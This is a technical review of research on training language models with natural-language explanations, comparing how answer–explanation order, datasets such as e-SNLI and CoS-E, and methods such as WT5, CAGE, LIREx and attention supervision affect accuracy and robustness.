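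WT5 generates its output from left to right, at each step picking the most probable next token given the input and the tokens it has already generated. It generates the label, such as "contradiction", before the explanation and can't change it afterwards, so the explanation can't influence the answer at test time. As in the e-SNLI joint model, explanations can affect answers only through training, by changing the weights that both depend on.

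The format of a label followed by an explanation is still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives an e-SNLI example in which the output begins with "Contradiction" and then explains that a woman cannot be asleep and giving a sign at the same time.

### What changes with the order

In theory, the order makes no difference. Jang and Lukasiewicz write the probability of a label *y* and an explanation *e* for an input *x* in two ways:

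p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y).

The top line is explain-then-predict and the bottom line is predict-then-explain. The two lines are equal, so a perfect model would do as well with either. The pipeline fits neither exactly, because its predictor receives *e* but not *x*.

In practice, the order matters because models learn each factor from limited data. Suppose *n* examples have both labels and explanations, and a much larger number, *m*, have only labels. Both factors in the top line involve explanations, so explain-then-predict can learn from only *n* examples unless the explainer generates the missing explanations. In the bottom line, p(y | x) can learn from all *n* + *m*. A joint model can also use all *n* + *m* if some targets omit the explanation, as in WT5's mixed training. Jang and Lukasiewicz's argument that a joint model is limited to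 *n* holds only if every target must include an explanation.

Putting the answer first also lets researchers request an explanation for any label. Jang and Lukasiewicz did this with a pair whose premise describes a bird flapping its wings on the water and whose hypothesis is that the duck is swimming in the lake. Given the gold label, neutral, their explainer wrote that not all birds are ducks and that flapping wings does not imply swimming. Given their predictor's incorrect label, contradiction, it wrote "A bird is not a duck." They suggest comparing such explanations to locate errors, and in this example the explainer seems to work better than the predictor. But if an explainer generates a justification for any label it is given, its explanations are poor evidence that the label is right.

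Training a model to write the explanation before the answer can make its predictions worse if the writer of the training explanations knew the answer, as the crowd workers for e-SNLI, CoS-E and ECQA did. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, tested this on predicting dementia from health records. A language model wrote the explanations after being given the correct outcome, and a clinical expert rated a sample of them highly. Fine-tuned models predicted worse when they had to write the explanation first than when they trained on labels alone. Moving the same text after the label removed the loss. Su and colleagues suggest that in training the label follows an explanation written with knowledge of the answer, whereas at test time it follows the model's own attempt, which may be misleading. The harm may be smaller in NLI, where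 one fact often settles the label, than in dementia prediction, where many of the risk factors in an explanation are also common in people who never develop the disease.

Writing the explanation first does influence the answer, at least in prompted models. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared three models' direct choices in a housing experiment with their choices when they also had to explain. When the choice came first, it matched the direct choice 99% of the time for Gemma, 96% for Qwen and 79% for Phi. When the explanation came first, the rates were 65%, 79% and 70%. A fifth of Phi's choices changed even when the choice came first, so the change in the prompt, or chance, must have been responsible. The same may be true of most of the changes when Phi explained first.

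Whether explaining before answering improves the answer depends on the model and the task. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), where the explanations were evidence taken from documents, the order of answer and explanation significantly affected GPT-4's labels on three datasets, mostly in favor of answering first. The order had no significant effect on Gemini 1.5's labels.

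Fine-tuning a model both to answer before explaining and to explain before answering can make its answers agree more across the two orders. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, using a version of e-SNLI with images as premises. On contradictions, Qwen-VL gave the same answer in both orders 58% of the time before fine-tuning and 94% after. Liang and colleagues treat agreement as a sign that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, but it could equally mean that the model ignores the explanation. For example, in their results on a task of matching captions to images, LLaVA nearly always picked the first image, and its answers agreed across the two orders 99% of the time in one condition.

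The table compares the arrangements at test time. The e-SNLI joint model counts as one model because its parts train together.

| Arrangement | Order | Models | Can the answer depend on the written explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI joint model | Answer, then explanation | 1 | No |
| MT-RE | Separate runs | 1 | No |
| WT5 | Answer, then explanation | 1 | No |
| Jang and Lukasiewicz's predict-then-explain | Answer, then explanation | 2 | No |
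| CAGE, rationalization | Answer, then explanation | 2 | No |
| CAGE, reasoning | Explanation, then answer | 2 | Yes, but also on the question |
| Pipeline | Explanation, then answer | 2 | Yes, and in NLI on nothing else |
| ST-RA | One explanation per answer, then a choice | 2 | Yes, but also on the task input |
| NILE | One explanation per label, then a choice | 4 | Yes, but in the main version also on the premise and hypothesis |

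## Does training on human explanations make answers more accurate?

Adding human explanations usually left accuracy unchanged or lowered it when researchers trained models on all the available labels and tested them on more questions of the same kind. The two notable exceptions are a large gain on CommonsenseQA, which later versions of the same method did not reproduce, and a gain of a third of a percentage point on SNLI.

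### e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues trained InferSent five times on labels alone and five times with an added component that writes explanations. Average test accuracy was 84.01% without explanations and 83.96% with them. Accuracy typically varied by about a quarter of a point from run to run, so training on about 549,000 explanations made no clear difference. The researchers considered this a good result because the network could now give a reason for each answer without losing accuracy.

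Generating an explanation before predicting the label lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. The pipeline scored 81.59% without attention in the explainer and 81.71% with it. The predictor scored 96.83% when given human explanations, so the errors came from generated explanations that supported the wrong label or were unclear.

However, more of the pipelines' explanations were correct. In a hand-graded sample of 100 test items, 35% of the joint network's explanations were correct (counting only items it had labeled correctly), compared with 50% for the plain pipeline and 64% for the pipeline with attention. Part of this improvement comes from how the researchers chose among their trained networks. They kept the joint network with the best label accuracy, but for the pipelines they kept the explainers that best predicted the wording of human explanations.

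With stronger models, the trade-off disappeared, and answering first gave more correct labels and more correct explanations. Kumar and Talukdar rebuilt the pipeline with pre-trained models, and it labeled 86.22% of sentence pairs correctly, while a RoBERTa model that labeled the pairs without explanations got 91.49%. They then had a generator explain the label RoBERTa had chosen. On average, their judges accepted 81 of the first 100 explanations, compared with 71 for the pipeline.

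NILE writes an explanation for every possible label before choosing a label. When it read the premise and hypothesis along with the explanations, its accuracy was between 90.73% and 91.12%, slightly below the baseline of 91.49%. When it read only the explanations, its accuracy fell to 88.11% or lower.

### CommonsenseQA and the CAGE result

Rajani and colleagues reported the most encouraging early result. On the 950 development questions of CommonsenseQA version 1.0, BERT scored 63.8% without explanations and 65.5% when its input included human explanations during training but not testing. CAGE, which gave BERT explanations generated by GPT during both training and testing, scored 72.6%.

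With human explanations, the model answered about 16 more questions correctly, which could easily be chance. CAGE's gain of 8.8 points, or about 84 questions, is too large to be chance. The 10% improvement reported in the paper's abstract comes from the test set, where CAGE scored 64.7% and the best earlier system scored 54.8%. That system used GPT to answer the questions directly, so the switch from GPT to BERT may account for some of the improvement.

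The gain disappeared on version 1.11, which has five choices per question. BERT scored 56.7% on the test set without explanations, 55.7% with CAGE and 58.2% with human explanations in training only. With 1,140 test questions, two models can differ by up to about four points by chance. These results make another gain of nearly nine points very unlikely, but they don't show that CAGE did harm or that the human explanations helped.

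Rajani and colleagues found that many of the explanations for questions CAGE got wrong contained the right answer. One question asks where you can store your spare linens near your socks. GPT wrote that a "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", but BERT still didn't choose "dresser drawers". BERT also confused choices with similar meanings, including in questions it had answered correctly when there were only three choices. The researchers concluded that adding an explanation to the input may not be enough, and that the classifier might need more explicit guidance on which part of the explanation to use.

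A replication by Hase and colleagues also gives reason to doubt the original gain. They rebuilt CAGE and tested it on the same 950 questions from version 1.0. With two T5 models, accuracy fell from 68.84% to 66.74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. With GPT-2 and BERT, which is closer to the original design, it fell from 67.89% to 63.16%. They reported no differences between these latter systems and the baseline, but a drop of nearly five points would be unusual by chance. The same design also lost 1.3 points on e-SNLI, whose test set is ten times as large.

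Without explanations, their BERT scored 67.89%, four points higher than Rajani and colleagues' BERT. A weak baseline may therefore account for part of CAGE's gain, but not all of it, since CAGE's 72.6% is well above even the stronger baseline.

The table shows accuracy in percent for the main comparisons. "Explanation first" covers pipelines, CAGE and the designs that write one explanation per answer.

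| Dataset | Study and model | No explanations | Answer and explanation trained together | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Camburu and colleagues, InferSent | 84.0 | 84.0 | 81.6 to 81.7 |
| e-SNLI | Wiegreffe and colleagues, T5-Base | 91.0 | 90.8 | 89.1 |
| e-SNLI | Hase and colleagues, T5-Base | 91.0 | 91.1 to 91.2 | – |
| e-SNLI, a tenth of the training data | Hase and colleagues, T5-Base | 88.1 | 88.0 to 88.4 | 87.7 |
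| CoS-E v1.0 | Rajani and colleagues, BERT | 63.8 | – | 72.6 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | Wiegreffe and colleagues, T5-Base | 69.2 | 64.8 | 53.5 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | Hase and colleagues, T5-Base | 68.8 | 69.0 to 69.3 | 66.7 to 68.8 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | Rajani and colleagues, BERT | 56.7 | – | 55.7 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | Wiegreffe and colleagues, T5-Base | 61.8 | 55.6 | 45.5 |

### Why two studies of T5-Base disagree

On version 1.0, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a joint T5-Base lost 4.3 points, but Hase and colleagues found no loss when they trained T5-Base on both tasks. Both groups used the same starting model and questions, so the difference must come from the method or from chance.

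One possible explanation is how each team obtained the model's answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues let T5 write its answer freely, so it could produce text that matched none of the choices. Hase and colleagues computed the probability of each answer choice and took the highest, which guarantees a valid answer.

This difference alone doesn't seem to matter much. Without explanations, T5-Base scored 69.16% on version 1.0 with free generation and 68.84% with scored choices, and 90.95% and 91.01% on the full SNLI data. Free generation could still hurt a joint model if learning to write a longer output made it more likely to garble the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw such errors when they added heavy noise to the inputs. The model sometimes left out the marker between answer and explanation, so they had to count the answer as wrong.

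Both studies let T5-Base generate its answers freely, in the same format, but on version 1.11 Narang and colleagues got 59.4% and Wiegreffe and colleagues got 55.6%. The way of producing answers can't explain this gap, which suggests a different cause.

The rules for choosing the final model may better explain the difference in results. Narang and colleagues kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues stopped training when the validation loss had not fallen for ten passes through the data. In a joint model, most of that loss comes from the words of the explanation, so stopping based on loss can select a model that writes explanations well but answers less accurately.

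Hase and colleagues did more to protect accuracy. They ran the model separately for answers and explanations, chose the weight between the two losses based on task accuracy, and kept the best of five training runs. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much the scoring contributed, but the evidence suggests that training and selection contributed more.

### A larger model and better-chosen explanations

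WT5-11B, the largest model that Narang and colleagues trained, has about fifty times as many parameters as T5-Base. It scored 92.3% on e-SNLI and 82.7% on version 1.11 of CoS-E, compared with 90.9% and 59.4% for the Base model. The best earlier systems, which didn't write explanations, scored 91.6% and 83.7%. They were different models from WT5-11B, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations.

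In another experiment, Narang and colleagues kept all the labels but removed explanations from the training data until only 100 remained. Accuracy stayed roughly constant on both datasets. If training on explanations had made WT5-11B more accurate, removing nearly all of them should have lowered its accuracy.

Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020) report the clearest gain on SNLI, in *LIREx*. They argued that earlier systems failed because they used bad explanations. A generator given the wrong label to explain will produce a false explanation. For example, if the premise is that a man is playing the drums and the hypothesis is that he is playing a musical instrument, a generator given the label "neutral" might produce the explanation that drumming doesn't always involve playing an instrument.

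LIREx tries to avoid this in four steps:

1. For each of the three labels, a model marks the words in the hypothesis that would matter most.
2. GPT-2 writes an explanation based on the marked words, without seeing the label.
3. A separate classifier reads the premise and hypothesis, estimates how likely each label is, and uses these estimates to select one of the three explanations.
4. A final classifier reads the premise, the hypothesis and the selected explanation, and chooses the label.

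Hiding the label matters because it lets GPT-2 write something true. When nothing in the hypothesis supports a label, the first model tends to mark words that suit the correct label, so all three explanations may be reasonable.

Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 91.55% to 91.87%. The gain is statistically significant but amounts to only about 31 of the 9,824 test pairs. It may not come from the content of the explanations. The final classifier learned from the probabilities given by the classifier in step 3 rather than directly from the gold labels, which can improve a model even without explanations. The selected explanation can also indicate which label the earlier classifier favored, giving the final classifier an extra prediction to use. In a related test, picking one of the three explanations at random brought accuracy back to the baseline of 91.55%.

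Zhao and Vydiswaran's diagnosis of the earlier failures is more convincing than their gain in accuracy. When they put NILE's explanations into their own system and picked one at random, accuracy fell to 85.58%. False explanations clearly reduce accuracy when a model has learned to use them.

### Four possible reasons

Noisy explanations can't be the main reason for the lack of gains. CoS-E v1.11 does contain many explanations unrelated to their questions, and on that dataset CAGE's gain disappeared and Wiegreffe and colleagues' joint model lost the most accuracy. But roughly nine in ten e-SNLI explanations are acceptable, and training on them didn't help either. WT5-11B's accuracy on CoS-E also didn't improve when Narang and colleagues removed most of the explanations, as it should have if noise were holding it back.

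Noise matters more when a model receives explanations as input. Rajani and colleagues rewrote the explanations for 50 questions to be misleading, and accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. Ordinary generated explanations can also reduce accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a T5 on questions with human explanations, then gave it explanations from a separately trained explainer. On both versions of CoS-E, it scored about 12 points lower than a T5 given only the questions. It had learned to rely on explanations written by people who knew the answer, but the explainer generated its explanations without access to the answer.

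When every token counts equally in the loss, as in WT5, explanation words dominate it, and a joint model gets much more training on explanations than on answers. This would account for some of the drops in accuracy, particularly when the total loss also determines when training stops. It would also fit the small drop on e-SNLI, where the model sees each of the three labels many thousands of times. CoS-E v1.0 has only 7,610 training questions, with 6,387 different answer choices, so the model has far less chance to learn the answers.

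Explanation length alone doesn't account for the pattern, however. Explanations average about 13 tokens in version 1.0 and 7 in version 1.11, yet the joint model lost more accuracy on version 1.11. Balancing the losses doesn't produce a gain either. Camburu and colleagues and Hase and colleagues both chose the loss weight that gave the best accuracy, and their models were about as accurate as one trained on labels alone.

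Most human explanations reveal the answer by their wording. Hase and colleagues suspect that models learn to pick up on this wording and neglect the rest of the explanation. If so, they learn little more from the explanation than from the label.

Wiegreffe and colleagues' results fit this suspicion. They gave the joint model's explanations to a second T5 that could not see the premise or hypothesis. It got 90.52% of the e-SNLI labels right, almost the same as the joint model's 90.81%. On CoS-E version 1.0, the second model got 62.00% right and the joint model 64.84%. The explanations conveyed the joint model's answers, including its mistakes, and gave the second model no way to do better. The joint model may have learned something else from human explanations, but that didn't help it choose answers.

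The same problem limits a pipeline, whose explainer learns to pick a label only by imitating explanations.

Many commonsense questions require recall more than a series of steps. In a long calculation, writing down each result makes the next step easier, but a model needs only one fact to know that people use a backpack to carry food on a hike. If it has the fact, it can usually answer without writing it down, and if it doesn't, it can't write a correct explanation. A model could learn missing facts from the explanations in the training data, but this helps only if other questions require the same facts.

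### When explanations can help in principle

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, worked out these conditions more formally. Training a model means finding weights *θ* that are probable given the inputs *X* and labels *Y*:

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ).

Explanations can enter this formula in three places. They can be part of the target *Y*, as in a joint model, or part of the input *X*, as in CAGE. They can also change the prior *p(θ)*, which favors some weights over others before the model is trained on any labels. For example, a prior can penalize the model for relying on words that people consider irrelevant.

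Hase and Bansal thought inputs were the most promising use. People won't be there to explain each new question, so their model searches the training data for explanations of similar items. For an input *x*, it finds the explanations *e* that seem most relevant and weights the answer it gets from each one:

p(y | x) = Σₑ p(y | x, e) · p(e | x).

It never retrieves an item's own explanation, which could give the answer away.

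One study used an artificial task to test whether explanations improve accuracy. Each input is a sequence of 20 numbers. One sequence begins with 962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40. The explanation says that 962 is a code for the numbers 80, 40, 17 and 27. The 1 means that the first two of these matter, so the model has to decide whether the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. It does, so the label is 1. The training data had 500 such codes with ten sequences each, which is very little data for working out what each code means.

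On a task designed to make explanations useful, RoBERTa got just over 60% of the labels right without explanations, where guessing would give 50%. With retrieved explanations, it got more than 98% right. Ten times as much training data without explanations raised its accuracy only to 87%. Explanations can therefore improve accuracy far more than extra labels, at least on a task like this.

Hase and Bansal varied the task to find out what this success depends on. With only a few codes and many examples of each, RoBERTa learned the rules without explanations. When every training sequence had its own code and the test used new ones, the gain shrank to 4.3 points, or 7.6 points if similar codes stood for similar numbers. When they removed the code from the sequences, which left the model no easy way to find the right explanation, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.

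The model also has to learn how to use the explanation. In one version, the explanations named only the two numbers to count, which a person would find clearer than a list of four. RoBERTa scored about 75%, roughly the accuracy of answering yes whenever either pair of numbers indicated yes. It treated the explanation as two more numbers at the end of a sequence. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that models interpret explanations as people do.

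"When Can Models Learn From Explanations?" found that retrieving explanations did not improve accuracy on e-SNLI or on two datasets about relations between people or things in a sentence. It suggests that each dataset fails at least one of six preconditions for retrieval to help.

Explanations may fail to improve accuracy on e-SNLI because the model doesn't need them. The task has three labels, one set of rules and more than half a million examples, so it resembles the artificial task with few codes. An explanation such as "Not all babies are blonde" also helps little with a pair about a man on a motorbike. CommonsenseQA, which Hase and Bansal didn't test, probably has the opposite problem, because its questions draw on so many different facts that an explanation for one will rarely help with another.

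### Does reasoning before answering help newer models?

Newer language models can write out their reasoning without training on e-SNLI or CoS-E. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to think step by step before it answers. The explanation then comes from the model, not from an annotator who knew the answer.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, compared reasoning before answering with answering directly for 14 models on 20 datasets. Reasoning first improved accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on mathematics, but made little or no difference on CommonsenseQA and other commonsense datasets. Adding worked examples to the prompt hardly changed which tasks benefited.

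Sprague and colleagues also collected 1,218 comparisons of model performance with and without written reasoning from 110 papers by other researchers. Reasoning before answering added an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% without reasoning and 56.8% with it. Sprague and colleagues don't count this small gain as a success, because writing out the reasoning takes more computation, which could instead be used to combine several direct answers.

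These results support the idea that commonsense questions depend more on recall than on step-by-step reasoning. Sprague and colleagues found that most of the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting came from carrying out calculations or derivations. One CommonsenseQA question asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The answer, a waterfall, has to be recalled rather than calculated.

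The results for NLI are less clear. Reasoning before answering rarely helped with NLI in the collected papers, but it did on CommitmentBank, a dataset often used as a small NLI test. Models must judge whether a speaker is committed to the truth of a clause, such as "she left" in "I don't think that she left", so careful analysis of a sentence may help more there than on SNLI's photo captions.

Sprague and colleagues tested models available in 2024 and thought that models trained more heavily to reason might benefit from explaining before answering on a wider range of tasks. On other tasks, neither *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) nor Su and colleagues (2026) found a general advantage to explaining first.

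## Do explanations help with few training examples or unfamiliar data?

Researchers hoped that explanations would discourage models from relying on shortcuts. If they do, the gain should appear on items where the shortcuts fail, or on datasets from other sources. The ordinary SNLI test set is poorly suited to measuring it because it has the same annotation artifacts as the training data. Explanations might also help more when a model has too few labels to learn the task from labels alone.

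In the hypothesis-only experiment by Camburu and colleagues, one network guessed the correct label about ten times as often as another produced a correct explanation. Neither network learned both tasks, so this doesn't show that learning to explain stops a model from guessing labels. A model trained on both could still take the label from a word in the hypothesis and use the premise only to write the explanation. Its label loss would be just as low as if it had compared the two sentences.

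### Moving to other datasets

Camburu and colleagues trained networks on SNLI with and without explanations, then tested them on two other NLI datasets without further training. SICK-E has short, simple sentences, many of them from image captions, while MultiNLI covers many kinds of written and spoken English. Average accuracy on SICK-E was 53.3% without explanations and 53.5% with them, compared with 57.0% and 57.2% on MultiNLI. Both differences are smaller than the usual variation between training runs.

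The network's ability to explain its labels carried over to SICK-E but not to MultiNLI. Among the SICK-E pairs it labeled correctly, 30.6% of its explanations were correct, not far below the 35% for SNLI. It labeled more than half of the MultiNLI pairs correctly, but only 1.9% of its explanations for those pairs were correct, and most were nonsense or off-topic.

Explanations helped somewhat more in a further test. Camburu and colleagues kept the part of each network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained small classifiers on those numbers for ten tasks, such as judging film reviews and detecting paraphrases. The network trained with explanations did significantly better than the ordinary one on four tasks and significantly worse on one. Learning to write text does not alone explain this benefit, because a control network that learned to reproduce the premise and hypothesis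 did worse than the ordinary one on six tasks and better on two. But the gains from explanations were small. On a test of opinion polarity, for example, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 88.8%.

Rajani and colleagues used the GPT model they had trained on CoS-E to write explanations for two new tasks, then trained BERT on each task with those explanations in its input. In SWAG, the model picks what happens next in a video from a written description, and in Story Cloze, it picks the ending of a short story. With the explanations, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6% on SWAG and from 89.8% to 89.5% on Story Cloze. The Story Cloze drop is only about six stories out of 1,870.

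Some of the explanations were useless. For a story about Ari, who makes pickles to save money and waits two weeks for them to sour, GPT's explanation was "pickles are the only thing that can be found in a jar." Other explanations pointed to the right ending, but BERT's accuracy still didn't improve, which is similar to what happened on version 1.11 of CommonsenseQA.

### When shortcuts point to the wrong answer

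In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) directly tested whether training on explanations changes how much models rely on shortcuts, using more than 700 training runs. They fine-tuned six models from the T5, BART and GPT-2 families, with 140 to 774 million parameters. They used 1,000 to 100,000 e-SNLI examples for NLI and 1,000 to 7,598 ECQA examples for commonsense questions.

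One version of each model was trained only on the labels. The other was trained on every example twice, once with the label alone and once with the label followed by the explanation. In early trials, models trained only on labels followed by explanations did worse, perhaps because they learned too much about writing explanations and too little about answering.

For NLI, Ross and colleagues used four tests in which a shortcut should fail:

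- SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.
- 333 SNLI test pairs whose artifacts point to the wrong label. A pair might have "sleeping" in it, for instance, without being a contradiction.
- Pairs from a dataset called CAD, in which people edited a sentence so that the label changed.
- Pairs from HANS, a dataset for catching models that rely on surface patterns such as word overlap. In a made-up example of this kind, the premise is "The judge near the lawyer laughed" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer laughed."

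With 1,000 training examples, explanations slightly improved accuracy in most cases. The table shows the change in percentage points for the four models with exact published figures.

| Model | SNLI accuracy without explanations | Change on SNLI | Hypothesis-only classifier fails | Misleading artifacts | Edited pairs | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 66.4% | +1.1 | +0.6 | +3.6 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
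| BART-Base | 75.4% | +0.2 | −0.2 | +1.4 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| T5-Large | 84.0% | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| BART-Large | 84.6% | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +0.4 |

BART-Large has the most convincing gains. Its improvement on the edited pairs is about five times the standard error, whereas GPT-2 Medium's 3.6-point gain on misleading artifacts could easily be due to chance. The HANS results are hard to interpret because all four models scored between 50% and 53% without explanations, and guessing would score about 50%.

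The content of the explanations mattered. When Ross and colleagues shuffled them, so that each example came with an explanation of a different pair, BART-Large did worse than with no explanations on every test except HANS, including by 2.1 points on the edited pairs. The real explanations therefore did more than reduce overfitting to the few labels.

With more training data, the benefit tended to disappear or reverse. Every model except BART-Large became less robust on some measures, mainly those based on the difficult SNLI pairs. The T5 models trained with explanations also did worse on HANS at every amount of data. Within each family, the larger model generally gained more or lost less. Much larger models might do better still, but the largest tested had 774 million parameters.

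For commonsense questions, the changes on items with misleading clues were mostly no larger than the standard error. There were also fewer artifacts to correct, with 43 in the ECQA data compared with 3,496 in the SNLI training data by the same statistical criterion. One of the 43 is the word "fountain", which appears in correct answers more often than it should.

A different way of using the explanations did improve robustness, even with the full SNLI training set. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) used the explanations to train BERT to attend to particular words, without training it to write anything. Each of BERT's many attention heads gives every word in the input a weight, which determines how much that word contributes to the representation BERT uses to choose a label.

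In one of their examples, the premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera", the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed", and the explanation is "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims." The method sets *eᵢ* to 1 for each word of the pair that also appears in the explanation, leaving out common words such as "a" and "is", and to 0 for the rest. It then divides by the total to get a target weight:

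dᵢ = eᵢ / Σₖ eₖ.

Here "dog" counts in both sentences, along with "swims" and "sleeping", so each of the four gets a target of 1/4. If *aₕᵢ* is the weight that head *h* gives to word *i*, and *H* is the number of heads being trained this way, the loss is

L = L_label + (λ / H) Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)².

The best version trained three heads in BERT's last attention layer, with λ = 1. BERT doesn't need an explanation at test time.

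With explanations, BERT's average accuracy over 25 runs rose from 89.8% to 90.2% on the SNLI test set and from 79.4% to 80.2% on the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. It also rose by almost one percentage point on both parts of MultiNLI, which BERT had not trained on, and from 56.8% to 58.4% on HANS, though the HANS gain is not significant after a correction for the number of tests. On ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool models, BERT scored about 32% with or without explanations, which is no better than guessing among three labels.

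Shuffling the target weights made BERT worse than the baseline on SNLI and MultiNLI, so the gains came from the choice of words. The gains are modest but more consistent than those from training models to write explanations. A likely reason is that the attention loss acts on the computation that produces the label, and it led BERT to attend more to the premise. The method discards most of what makes an explanation free text; for example, it keeps the words "dog", "swims" and "sleeping", but not the statement that a dog can't sleep while it swims. Highlighted words can supply the same kind of target.

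Stacey and colleagues also rebuilt LIREx, the system that had gained a third of a point on SNLI by selecting among generated explanations, with BERT in place of RoBERTa. This version had four times as many parameters as BERT alone, and it scored 1.0 point higher on SNLI but 0.9 lower on MultiNLI. Zhao and Vydiswaran had reported that LIREx transferred to MultiNLI significantly better than earlier studies. Both results can be true because they compared LIREx with earlier systems that used explanations, which are easier to beat than a model that uses none.

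### Can explanations replace labels?

If explanations let an NLI model reach the same accuracy with fewer labels, they seem to do so only when the training set is small. The best evidence of such a saving is a comparison by Ross and colleagues, in which 1,000 explanations raised ordinary SNLI accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points. With about 55,000 examples, a tenth of the SNLI training set, Hase and colleagues found almost no difference between T5-Base with and without explanations.

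It isn't clear that explanations are worth the cost of writing them. Ross and colleagues compared models trained on equal numbers of examples, but writing an explanation takes much longer than choosing a label, so someone with a fixed budget would need to know whether 1,000 explained examples beat a larger number with only labels. In Hase and Bansal's artificial task, models trained with explanations did beat models trained on ten times as many labeled examples, but each explanation in that task helped with far more other examples than an e-SNLI explanation does.

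The kind of explanation also matters. Trained on 1,000 ECQA questions without explanations, BART-Large scored 48.3%. Ross and colleagues found that adding the facts that support the right answer raised the score by 2.2 points. Adding the full paragraphs, which also refute the wrong answers, lowered it by 2.3 points, and adding the refutations alone lowered it by 4.1. Scores still fell when the longer texts were cut to the maximum length of the supporting ones, so length was not the cause. Results for the other models varied, and GPT-2 Medium gained from all three kinds. Still, the refutations that ECQA's designers required don't seem to make the explanations better for training, although judges strongly preferred ECQA's explanations to CoS-E's.

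Some models can learn to answer and explain from far fewer than 1,000 examples. *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned models on 48 examples (16 per label for e-SNLI). It repeated this with 60 random samples, because results from so few examples depend heavily on which ones are chosen. It used T5 for e-SNLI and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with extra training on question answering, for ECQA. It also prompted GPT-3 with 28 to 45 examples, without changing its weights.

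The table shows accuracy and plausibility. For plausibility, three people judged whether each explanation justified the answer, on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). They rated only explanations for questions the model answered correctly.

| Model | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI plausibility | ECQA accuracy | ECQA plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 or UnifiedQA, Base | 79.2% | 16.7 | 41.4% | 25.5 |
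| T5 or UnifiedQA, Large | 84.8% | 32.7 | 57.2% | 30.3 |
| T5 or UnifiedQA, 3 billion parameters | 87.4% | 41.6 | 65.9% | 34.2 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 65.4% | 42.4 | 60.6% | 45.1 |
| Human explanations | – | 77.4 | – | 70.9 |

Larger fine-tuned models are more accurate and give more plausible explanations, but even the best explanations are far less convincing than human ones. Answering was easier to learn than explaining. T5-Base labeled almost four in five e-SNLI pairs correctly, but its explanations for those pairs scored only 16.7 for plausibility.

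These results don't show that explanations reduced the number of labels the models needed, because every model in the table learned or saw both labels and explanations. Much of the accuracy on e-SNLI probably came from earlier training. T5's original training included MultiNLI, which covered the same task and label names. Ross and colleagues chose a version of T5-Large to avoid this advantage, and it needed 1,000 labels to reach 84.0%, about the same accuracy as Marasović and colleagues' T5-Large reached with 48 examples.

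The input format also had a large effect. When Marasović and colleagues removed the words "premise:" and "hypothesis:" from one UnifiedQA prompt, accuracy on e-SNLI fell from 75.0% to 40.7% because the model could not distinguish the two sentences' roles. A study of explanations in this setting would have to control the format carefully to detect an effect of one or two percentage points.

### How few explanations does a model need?

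A model trained on plenty of labels may need very few explanations to learn to write its own. As Narang and colleagues reduced the number of explanations used to train WT5-11B to 100, the BLEU score of its e-SNLI explanations fell gradually but stayed above that of Camburu and colleagues' network, which was trained on the full set. BLEU is a poor measure of these explanations, so this result is better evidence of their style than of their correctness.

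On CoS-E, the score didn't fall, and Narang and colleagues judged the explanations to be about as good as those from the model trained on the full set. That is a low standard, because raters had accepted only 30% of that model's CoS-E explanations and 16% of the human-written ones.

Extractive explanations needed more examples. On a dataset of film reviews, the overlap between the passages WT5 picked out and those people had marked fell almost to zero as the number of training explanations decreased toward 100. Each review can have several marked passages, and Narang and colleagues suggest that learning to produce many of them takes more training than learning to write one sentence.

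WT5-11B was also trained on e-SNLI together with MultiNLI examples that had labels but no explanations. Raters judged 82% of its MultiNLI explanations correct, compared with 90% on e-SNLI. Camburu and colleagues had found only 1.9% correct on MultiNLI. Much of the improvement is probably real, since WT5-11B is a far stronger model, but it had also trained on MultiNLI labels, and its raters had an easier question to answer. They judged whether the explanation supported the label the model had predicted, so a good defense of a wrong label could count as correct.

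Transfer from e-SNLI to CoS-E was less reliable. Narang and colleagues had to format the commonsense questions like NLI inputs, for example by replacing "question:" with "premise:", before WT5 produced explanations for them. WT5 then wrote an explanation for most questions, but the paper reports only selected examples and no rating of their quality. Even the selected examples include a weak one, in which WT5 was asked where to obtain a bass fiddle, answered "music store" and explained that "A bass fiddle is an instrument."

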